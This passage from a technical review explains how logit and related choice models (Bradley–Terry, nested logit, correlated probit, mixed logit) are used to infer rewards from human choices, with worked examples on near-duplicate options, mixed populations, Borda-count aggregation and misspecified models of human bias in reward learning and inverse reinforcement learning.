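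In tests on four data sets in which raters often disagreed, the extra labels usually improved the reward model. With one small language model as the base and training data from MultiPref, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, 73.2% for the model using averages and spreads without the extra labels, and up to 82.1% with them. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, one version with the extra labels scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. Half of the extra labels gave most of the benefit.

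However, those labels came from an existing reward model or from large language models acting as judges, and the competing methods didn't receive them. Some of the improvement may come from the information about answer quality that these models add, rather than from the spreads.

### Comparison with contextual utility

Contextual utility also gives each pair its own precision, by dividing the utility difference by the range of outcome utilities in the pair. It requires the analyst to know different things than the newer methods do.

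| Method | What determines precision | What it needs besides the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual utility | The range of utilities in the pair | A list of the possible prizes |
| Ghosal and colleagues | The kind of feedback | 20 responses to tasks with known rewards, for each kind |
| Horter and colleagues | Whether the chosen answer looks biased | A judge, 20 labelled examples of each bias, and a validation set with right answers |
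| Fang and colleagues | The spread of opinion about each answer | Two quality labels for a good share of the answers |

Contextual utility is the easiest of the four to apply, because an experimenter who designs the gambles already knows the prizes. It is also the least flexible, and it can't represent a rater who is tired or a flaw that is hard to see.

This scaling doesn't transfer directly to reward models either. Two answers with definite rewards are like two sure amounts of money, so the scaled gap is always 1, which implies that raters are equally reliable on every pair. Applying the scaling would require a wider context, such as the best and worst answers a rater has seen for the same prompt.

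Contextual utility offers another explanation for failures of Xing's loop test. An example is the person from earlier who cares only about average payouts and chooses among lotteries C, D and E. At precision 1, the log odds are 2/300 for C over D, 10/300 for D over E and 12/400 for C over E. The first two sum to 0.04, but the third is 0.03, so no set of scores fits all three. This person's values and attention stay the same throughout, and the choices fail the test only because the range of prizes differs between the pairs.

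## Similar options, missing options and mixed populations

Luce derived the logit model from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. In a 1960 review of Luce's book, Gerard Debreu objected that the assumption fails when two options are nearly the same. Economists usually illustrate this objection with an example about buses.

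Suppose half of a city's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half of the commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each colour of bus. But the logit model gives the car and the red bus equal values, because equally many people chose them, and it gives the blue bus the same value as the red one. It therefore predicts that a third of the commuters will choose each option, which means that a third of the drivers would switch to the bus.

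The mistake comes from the independent shocks in the random utility version of the model. With two buses, a commuter gets two separate draws that might favour the bus, but the real reasons for taking the bus on a given day, such as snow or a flat tyre, apply to both colours. At precision 1, two identical options are together worth ln 2, or 0.69, more than one, and a thousand are worth 6.9 more.

### Counting near-identical routes

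Robots that learn from demonstrations face the same problem, because there are usually countless ways to make almost the same movement. *LESS is More*, a 2020 paper by Andreea Bobu and colleagues, illustrates this with a person who can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If the two routes are equally good, the Boltzmann model predicts that the person will go left half the time. If the robot's list also contains two more routes almost identical to the one on the right, the predicted share falls to a quarter.

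Their correction divides each route's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(route) ∝ exp(R(route)) / D(route)

Here R is the reward and D adds up the route's similarity to every route on the list, itself included. The similarity of two routes falls along a bell curve as the distance between their features grows. Three identical routes on the right each have D = 3, so each gets a third of its former weight, and the share going left returns to one half.

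To test this, the researchers showed 40 people one route on each side of an obstacle, and 19 of them (47.5%) chose the left. Another 37 people saw two extra routes on the right, and 15 of them (41%) chose the left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23% and the corrected model 47.5%. The paper's test rejects the Boltzmann prediction (p of about 0.01), but it treats the first group's 47.5% as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value to about 0.08, so the study favours the corrected model but is not conclusive.

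The number of similar options also affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. A robot using the Boltzmann model learns little from a demonstrated route with many similar alternatives, because the model already gives routes of that kind a high combined probability. It learns too much from a route with few similar alternatives.

Twelve people then guided a robot arm that was carrying a coffee mug. Nobody can list every path the arm could take, so the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop and the robot learned from one demonstration, the corrected model's results varied less from sample to sample than the ordinary model's, provided the samples had no more than 100 paths. When the robot learned from all twelve demonstrations, the ordinary model's results varied less. Neither comparison shows which model was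 more accurate, because the researchers didn't know the true rewards.

The correction also depends on the robot measuring similarity as people do. If a walker avoids one of the right-hand routes because it is muddy and the robot has no feature for mud, the robot will treat that route as similar to the other right-hand routes, although the walker does not.

### More than two answers per question

Sentences can also be near-duplicates of each other. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that guesses someone's favourite pet. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs and cats, adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" shouldn't reduce the share of votes for "dog", but under the logit model that share falls from a half to a third.

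Including similar answers in a question can make a reward model favor the minority's preference. Suppose 60% of raters want one kind of answer, 40% want another, and each rater picks at random among answers of the kind they like. If a question offers two answers of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, the votes split 30%, 30% and 40%. A logit model fitted to those votes scores the minority's answer higher than each of the majority's by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If the question offered one answer of each kind, the majority's would score higher by ln(3/2), or 0.41.

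In practice a language model writes the answers that raters see. If it writes the majority's kind 80% of the time and raters pick the best of four, all four answers are of that kind in 41% of questions. Including those questions, the majority's kind wins 76% of the time. This is less than its 80% share of the answers shown, so the fitted model scores it lower than the other kind. For the model to score it higher at this 80% share, the majority would have to exceed 66% of raters, compared with 50% if raters saw pairs. The more often the language model already writes what most people want, the larger the majority has to be.

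Xu and colleagues found the same reversal in a real reward model, though they used simulated raters and a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones, which the simulated raters chose about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases, but one trained on questions with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers picked it in less than half.

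Pairwise comparisons can also cause problems. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the range of people's preferences, uses the probability a language model gives each exact wording as that wording's reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the model can phrase in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that it can phrase in 100 ways. Each wording of the popular idea becomes 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other, so the model expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour longer messages because they have more paraphrases.

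Later work has given developers more reason to collect choices from larger sets. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) trained language models on best-of-several choices and partial rankings, and these models outperformed models trained on pairs. One of the two choice models they used was the ordinary logit, so larger sets don't always cause the problem that Xu and colleagues found. Its severity depends on how unevenly the answers in each set divide into groups of near-duplicates.

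Language models that act as raters or economic agents can also break the assumption. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model answering with a single token follows the logit formula exactly, given its internal scores for the tokens. Yet adding an option that was clearly worse than another routinely changed the odds between the original two. Both can be true because the list of options is part of the prompt, and changing the prompt can change all the scores.

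### Options the person never considered

The sum in the logit formula runs over the options that the person chose among. These are known when a rater compares two answers on a screen, but a robot watching a demonstration has to guess what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, plainer packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

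Freedman and colleagues classified such errors by whether the best option was available to the person and by how the robot's list of options differed from the true one. They simulated 24 cases of each kind in small grid worlds with a goal and patches of lava. Regret in the table is how much worse the robot did than it would have with the correct list, so a negative number means the wrong list helped.

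| Class | Was the best option open to the person? | Robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Omits some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Omits some and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options, including the best one | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Omits some and adds others, including the best one | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most wrong lists did no harm. A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly. The person picks the same best option from either list, so swapping the person's list with the robot's turns an A1 case into an A2 case and reverses the sign of the regret. In B3, a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7, produced the high average.

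Those disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose someone who hates delay can get home in 9 or 10 minutes and takes the 9-minute route, but the robot's list has routes of 5, 7 and 9 minutes. If the robot starts with equal probabilities that each minute is worth −1 or +1 to the person, then at precision 1 it assigns a 98% probability to the person enjoying delay. With the correct list, it would assign a 73% probability to the person disliking delay.

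Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards a long list, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The advice is reasonable if the person could have taken the best option. It hardly helps in the example, where adding the missing 10-minute route lowers the robot's confidence in the wrong answer only from 98% to 94%. Similarly, in one of their simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also included a path that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. The extra path led to a regret of 0.67.

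People can also overlook a feature of the options rather than a whole option. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models this by giving each feature its own precision, which is low for features the demonstrator neglected. The robot then draws the person's attention to those features, asks for new demonstrations, and models them with different precisions from the old ones.

### What a pooled score measures

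Reward models usually learn from many people, and a population with mixed tastes doesn't choose like one person who makes random errors. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes a mistake. The table shows the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model when every pair gets the same number of votes.

| Pair | Share choosing the first answer | Share that the fitted model predicts |
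|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted rewards are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so B comes first even though 60% of raters like A best. Without C in the data, which all the raters think is worse than B, A would come first, with a reward 0.41 above B's. Unequal attention produced a similar reversal in Xing's example.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The scores here are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. The theorem assumes that every pair is compared equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

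Ranking B first is defensible, since everyone puts it first or second. But an option's Borda count depends on which other options it is compared with. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the count relative to whichever responses the developer sampled for comparison. Rawat likewise concludes that pooled comparisons give an aggregation rule that depends on the sampling, the model of the labels and the loss, rather than recovering a neutral "human preference".

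Near-duplicates therefore matter again, even when raters see only pairs. If the pool contains three extra paraphrases of A, and raters split evenly between them, A wins 54% of its comparisons and B wins 52%, so A overtakes B although no rater's opinion has changed. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit has this weakness and propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the data. In a test on one prompt, with language models writing and judging the answers, adding near-copies changed the weighted rewards much less than the standard ones. Like the correction for robot routes, the weighting needs a good measure of similarity.

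The dependence on opponents also lets people manipulate rankings. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), a developer can raise a language model's place on a public ranking by choosing which models to enter. Raters can also change a ranking by lying about their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretended to rank B last, A would win with a Borda count of 60%, ahead of C with 50% and B with 40%.

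### Strong minority preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues are more concerned that the Borda count ignores how much people care. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for students from low-income families. If the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who could get a grant and −1 to everyone else, its average value is 1.2. But 80% of users prefer responses without it, so its fitted reward is −1.39 and training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

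The fitted ranking does agree with average utility when people's departures from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because opinions about grants vary much more than opinions about, say, essay tips.

Analysing the comparisons differently does not fix this in general, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the estimated average can be wrong by any amount, even with only two raters and two answers. Suppose one rater favours the first answer by 5 and the other favours the second by 5, both with precision 1. The votes split evenly and the average gap is zero. If the first rater favoured their answer by 50 instead, the average gap would be 22.5, but the split would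 only move to 50.3% to 49.7%, because that rater was already nearly certain to vote for the first answer.

A developer can try to detect disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of values for each answer, using a public data set in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range reduced the 25% to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Avoiding contested answers in this way is sensible when the dispute is about harm, but it would also steer the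 chatbot away from the grant information.

### Nested logit

Economists have developed several models that drop the independence assumption. The nested logit sorts options into groups, or nests, and lets the shocks within a nest be correlated. At precision 1, a nest has the weight

W = [Σ exp(v(j)/τ)]^τ

where the sum runs over the options in the nest. The probability of choosing something from a nest is its weight divided by the total weight of all the nests, and within a nest people choose by an ordinary logit with values v/τ. The parameter τ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the shocks are independent and the model is the ordinary logit, and as τ approaches 0 the options in a nest share a single shock.

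When the two buses are in one nest and the car is on its own, the share of drivers is 1/(1 + 2^τ). This is 33% when τ is 1, 41% when it is 0.5, and close to 50% when it is near 0. In the study of routes around an obstacle, the Boltzmann prediction corresponds to a τ of 1 and the corrected prediction to a τ of 0. The observed 41% fits a τ of about 0.26, which suggests people treated the three routes on the right as similar but not identical.

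The odds between two options in the same nest still don't depend on the other options, so the model helps only if the analyst groups the options correctly. Cars and buses are easier to group than chatbot answers. Tang and Feng list nested logit among the models their training method could in principle use, but they tried only the ordinary logit and a model based on rankings.

### Correlated probit

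The correlated probit needs no nests because it allows any correlation between the shocks to any two options. A developer can therefore learn from data that people who like the red bus tend to like the blue bus, or that people who like one film tend to dislike another. Knowing the correlations also lets the developer use a person's past choices to predict their next one.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that anonymous pairwise choices cannot reveal these correlations. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same vote share for every pair. In the simplest case, all the options have the same average utility, and every pair splits evenly whether the options are unrelated or near-duplicates. Pairwise choices do still reveal which of two options has the higher average utility.

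Asking people to pick the best of three options can reveal which options share a shock. If the car and the two buses have equal averages and independent shocks of equal size, each gets a third of the choices, but if the buses share a shock, the split is 50%, 25% and 25%. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the averages and correlations, apart from the unit of utility and any shock that moves every option equally. The number of answers needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options. That number is manageable for a menu, but not for every answer a chatbot might give, unless the model can generalise from features of the text.

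The theorem concerns choices with no record of who made them. If the same person picks A over B and B over C, and their tastes don't change between the two choices, their answers rank all three options. Developers who record which rater gave each label may therefore be able to learn about correlations from pairs.

In one simulation with strong correlations and equal averages, the researchers used a person's ranking of four options to predict their choice between two others. The probit trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while the logit and the probit trained on pairs did no better than chance. On real data, the probit's gain over the logit was small. For sushi, it raised accuracy from 66% to 68% on one set of items and made no difference on another, and for films the two models were about equally accurate.

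The correlations mattered more when deciding what to offer. Under the logit, the best two-item sushi menu was two kinds of tuna, which mostly please the same people. Under the best-of-three probit, the best menu replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who care less for tuna.

### Mixed logit

The mixed logit, or random-coefficients logit, lets tastes vary across the population. Each person follows an ordinary logit with their own tastes θ, and the share of the population that chooses option i is the average over everyone:

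P(i) = ∫ [exp(v(i; θ)) / Σ exp(v(j; θ))] f(θ) dθ

where f describes how common each set of tastes is. Suppose half of the commuters value the car 4 more than any bus, and the other half value every bus 4 more than the car. With one bus colour, half of them drive. With two colours, 96.5% of the car lovers and 0.9% of the bus lovers drive, which makes 48.7% overall. Each commuter still obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the population does not. In 2000 Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes.

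*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies a closely related model to reward learning. Each person's weights on a shared list of features are drawn from an unknown population, and each person chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. The aim is to infer a new person's weights from a few of their comparisons. This avoids averaging the low-income student's choices with everyone else's, but it requires several comparisons from each person.

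Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, also use the mixed logit, to modify direct preference optimization. They make the multiplier β random but keep the reward the same for everybody. Because β is always positive, all raters agree on which answer is better and differ only in how reliably they choose it. For pairs, averaging over β replaces the logistic curve with another rising curve that flattens out more slowly. The method improved overall performance by 11.2 points for one of the two small language models they trained. It still treats a rater who wants the opposite answer as someone who agreed with the majority but chose against it by chance.

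## How far a wrong model of human error misleads reward inference

In the logit model, mistakes are random, but many human mistakes are systematic. A short-sighted person consistently neglects distant rewards, and someone who misremembers a timetable misses the same bus every morning. A reward function fitted to such behaviour can represent the mistake as a preference.

### One behaviour, many explanations

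A robot might avoid this by learning people's values and their mistakes together. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They suppose the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help. The robot has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour.

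Suppose a driver always takes the slow road. Each row of the table explains this equally well.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Delay is good | Picks the best option |
| Delay is bad | Picks the best option, but wrongly believes the slow road is faster |
| Delay is bad | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing matters | Takes the slow road whatever the reward |

A robot that chooses a road for the driver has to identify which row is right. If it only had to predict the driver, it could ignore these differences and imitate the driver's past choices. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that imitation works well when data are abundant and new situations resemble old ones.

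Any reward fits any behaviour, because for every reward, some planner produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot then does for the person, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest possible.

Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Their argument has four steps:

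1. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into a useless pair. For example, the reward can be 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximises it. Such pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
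3. Two minus signs turn the correct pair into one with the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The behaviour is the same and the program is hardly longer.
4. Any pair that people would consider reasonable is longer than the useless ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express the extra operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the fourth as a conjecture. They point out that biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer values from behaviour. These points suggest that a reasonable pair is complicated, but not that a shorter program could generate the same behaviour. If people do have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest program that generates their behaviour may be one that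 describes both the goals and the imperfections.

The third step doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it leads only to a tie, which a modest assumption can break. If people do better than chance at getting what they want, the pair with the opposite reward is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few "normative assumptions" of this kind, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since observers often agree about what another person wants.

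However, doing better than chance is a weak requirement. A driver who enjoys the slow road and one who wrongly thinks it is faster could both meet it over a lifetime of choices. The Boltzmann model makes a much stronger assumption that is enough to choose between rewards, but no one fits it exactly.

### Small biases and the size of the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of a person gives a nearly correct reward. They measure model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and predicted behaviour, and reward error as the distance between the true and fitted parameters.

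Their first result is that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an almost perfect model of human behaviour can still lead to a badly wrong reward. For any finite set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, yet the fitted reward's distance from the true reward is at least half the distance between the two most distant candidate rewards.

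The construction places the bias around the recorded data. Suppose the robot has recorded a steering angle of 12.41 degrees. Under one particular reward, the imaginary person greatly favours angles very close to 12.41 and otherwise behaves as the model predicts. That reward explains the recording best, but a robot that doesn't know about the bias picks a different one. The person's overall behaviour stays close to the model only if the favoured range is so narrow that they would almost never steer within it and produce the data that mislead the robot.

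The second result is more encouraging but needs two conditions. The first is that exactly one reward fits the data best under the true model of the person. The second, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least some fixed amount c everywhere. Then, on average over data sets,

(fitted reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × divergence

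where the divergence is averaged over the situations that the person actually encounters.

With unlimited data, the fitted reward gives the person's actions the highest average log-probability the model can reach. Because of the curvature, moving from the fitted reward to the true one lowers this average by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. At the true reward, the average is below that of a perfect description of the person by exactly the divergence. The fitted reward can't do better than a perfect description, so c/2 times the squared distance is at most the divergence.

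For example, suppose a minute's delay costs a driver 1 unit, and the robot considers costs from 0 to 3 at precision 1. The Boltzmann model predicts that the driver will take the faster of two roads, which saves a minute, 73.1% of the time. Because of some bias, the driver actually takes it 68% of the time. The divergence is 0.0064 and c is 0.045, so the error can be at most 0.53. The robot infers a cost of 0.75, an error of 0.25. If the robot allowed costs of any size, the error would have no guaranteed limit, because the logit curve flattens at large gaps and no positive c holds for every cost.

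Strong log-concavity fails if an action becomes less likely and then more likely as a parameter rises. Hong and colleagues give an example from a small grid, where going up is best if a prize is worth less than 4 or more than 6, but not in between. The $60 gamble from the economics of risk is another example, because under strong utility the chance of taking it falls and then rises as risk aversion increases. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a robot that uses strong utility to estimate risk aversion from this gamble.

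To test the theory, Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, or who discounted the future too heavily. The robot had to infer the value of a distant goal when a smaller reward was closer. The error in the inferred reward rose with the divergence between the robot's model of the person and the person's actual behavior, without sudden jumps. The same happened in Lunar Lander, where the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad and the robot has to infer where the pad is.

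Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the human. They then changed the robot's model step by step from a near-perfect player to this network, and the error in the pad's inferred position fell.

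This is evidence that real biases need not behave like the constructed one. But the robot had only one number to infer, and the best model it tried was the same network that had produced the behaviour. Nobody can build such a model for most values we care about, because that requires knowing how the person would act under every possible reward.

### Errors that an inference method tolerates

The distance between two sets of reward parameters can be a misleading measure of how much the rewards differ. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot but leaves the person's preferences unchanged. A tiny reward for delay and a tiny penalty for it are close together but imply opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead use a distance that is never more than 1 and is zero when two rewards rank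 all policies (rules for what to do in every situation) in the same order.

In their longer paper of the same year, Skalse and Abate work out which departures from a model are harmless for every reward function.

| Model the robot assumes | How the person really differs | What the robot still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy | A different precision | The ranking of all policies |
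| Boltzmann | Any behaviour that gives every action some chance and the best action the highest | The best policies, but not always the ranking of the others |
| Perfect optimality | Any difference at all | Neither is guaranteed |
| Any of the three | A slightly different discount factor, or slightly different beliefs about what actions lead to | Neither is guaranteed |

The first row is the familiar case of a common rescaling, which is the only departure the Boltzmann model tolerates if the robot needs the full ranking.

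An example for the second row is a driver who takes the better road 60% of the time at every junction, however much time the other road would lose. At precision 1, the robot infers that every wrong turn lowers the reward by 0.41. It still finds the best route, but it prefers one wrong turn that loses an hour to two that lose a minute each, because it counts only the number of wrong turns.

The last row is the most worrying, because nobody knows a person's discount factor exactly. Suppose a deal pays 951 now and costs 1,000 at the next step. To someone with a discount factor of 0.95, it is worth 951 − 950 = 1, so at precision 1 they accept it 73.1% of the time. From that rate, a robot that knows the deal pays 951 now but assumes a discount factor of 0.94 infers that the later cost is 1,011. At that cost, the deal would be worth −9 under the person's actual discount factor. If the robot later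 learns the right discount factor but keeps the reward it inferred, it will refuse the deal on the person's behalf.

The error is large because two big amounts almost cancel. False beliefs cause the same problem when large gains and losses cancel at the probabilities the person believes but not at those the robot assumes. Skalse and Abate prove that even arbitrarily small errors in the discount factor or in these beliefs can leave the inferred reward about one half or more away from the true reward.

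These are worst-case results over all reward functions. Hong and colleagues found that short-sightedness caused only moderate errors, but their robot had only one unknown number to infer, which left little room for large amounts to cancel. A robot that can consider only a few plausible rewards is better protected if the true reward is among them.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of behaviour is safe against every small change in what the person does. Their proof uses people who are nearly indifferent between their options. Someone who picks the fast road 50.1% of the time seems to dislike delay, but if that falls to 49.9%, they seem to like it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such people may be unlikely, so this result is less of a practical concern than the one about discount factors.

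### When a bias makes values easier to infer

A robot can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one if it knows what the bias is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, and told the robot exactly which bias each person had and how strong it was. In 20 randomly generated decision problems, every kind of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the robot learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. They picked the best strength for each bias, so the result doesn't show that biases usually help.

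Rational people with different values may behave identically. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a rational person always walks around a hole to a prize worth 4, whether a nearer prize is worth 0 or 1. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearer prize if it is worth 1, so their route reveals something about that prize's value that the rational person's route does not.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. The robot knew how far ahead the driver planned, and it inferred the reward by watching the driver merge into traffic. The last column converts their average log loss into the typical probability the robot assigned to the true reward. A robot that learned nothing would assign it 25%.

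| Steps the driver plans ahead | Average log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if their reward put enough weight on speed.

The robot lost far more when it wrongly assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational than when it modelled the bias correctly. This difference was larger than the differences between correctly modelled biases, and the robot could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour altogether. Suppose a near prize is worth 1 and a far prize is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. A person who can't plan far enough ahead to consider the far prize takes the near one. This choice reveals nothing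 about the far prize, so the robot should keep the chance that it is worth 4 at 50%. But a robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality with precision 10, the value Chan and colleagues used, puts that chance at about one in ten trillion.

The high precision causes much of the damage. At precision 1, the robot would still put the chance at 6%, which is wrong but easier to correct. This fits what Ghosal and colleagues advise, which is to guess a low precision, although a low guess doesn't reveal that the person is short-sighted.

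In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a robot that knew the kind of bias a person had, but not its strength, did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model. A robot also did better if it assumed steep discounting when the person actually had a short planning horizon. The people were simulated because researchers can't give real people a chosen bias or check an inferred reward against their true one.

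### Modelling a bias and learning one

One way to use this finding is to write the bias into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and temptation. Its agents still choose by the logit formula, but they discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Unlike discounting at a constant rate, hyperbolic discounting can make people change their minds as a reward gets closer.

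Suppose k is 1. A doughnut gives 10 when eaten and −9 a step later, and a vegetarian lunch gives −2 and then 8. The doughnut shop is three steps from home, on the way to the café, which is five steps from home.

| | Value from home | Value at the doughnut shop | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 0.70 | 5.50 | 1 |
| Vegetarian lunch | 0.81 | 1.33 | 6 |

Someone who sets off for the café without foreseeing the temptation ends up eating a doughnut, while someone who foresees it may take a longer route that avoids the shop. The ordinary logit model can only treat the abandoned trip and the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model can explain both by temptation, or by a false belief such as thinking that another restaurant is open when it is closed, and it infers the person's tastes, beliefs, discounting and precision together.

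In the main example from Evans and colleagues, an agent eats at the doughnut shop twice and takes a detour to the vegetarian café once. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts, but theirs gives a 59% probability that it prefers the café. When they showed the same three trips to 50 people, only 27 (54%) thought the agent preferred the café, which is weak evidence that people share the model's conclusion. The other experiments are better evidence. When 120 people rated explanations for a single trip, the explanations they rated highest were giving in to temptation and avoiding it. But people judged an imaginary agent in all of these experiments, so the results can't show whether the model recovers anyone's real preferences.

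The other approach is to learn the bias from data. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. They either gave it some tasks with known rewards or started it close to noisy rationality and let it adapt. Both methods rely on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann called for. Chan and colleagues say the benefit over the Boltzmann model was very limited, which Shah's team attributed to the network being less reliable than exact planning. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

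### Changing what the person experiences

An observer who can intervene may be able to detect a bias that watching alone does not reveal. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a person who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and learns from what they perceive. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

Suppose the person mistakes half of all failures for successes. Two options that succeed 40% and 60% of the time then seem to succeed 70% and 80% of the time, and the person behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed at those higher rates. An observer who doesn't know the real success rates can't tell the two people apart, however long they watch. In an extreme case, someone who perceives every success as a failure and every failure as a success learns to choose the worse option, and behaves like an unbiased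 person for whom that option is better.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more confident people are in an option, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. The observer can test for this bias by making a favourite option fail many times in a row. A person with a strong confirmation bias keeps choosing the option when an unbiased person would give up on it.

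The guarantee applies only to people who are very confident. If the chance of noticing a failure is the square of the person's doubt, the test's error rate stays within 6% only for someone who already thinks the option succeeds about 99% of the time. In practice, few people would want an assistant to sabotage their choices in order to learn about them. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

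### Comparison with errors in measured risk aversion

In the economics of risk, random errors pull choice shares towards one half, so they can make a strong attitude to risk look moderate. Systematic biases instead shift the inferred reward towards the outcomes they lead to. A short-sighted person seems not to care about the future, and a player who misjudges gravity seems to be aiming for a nearer landing pad. An analyst who knows which bias is present can often predict the direction of the error, even if they cannot correct it.

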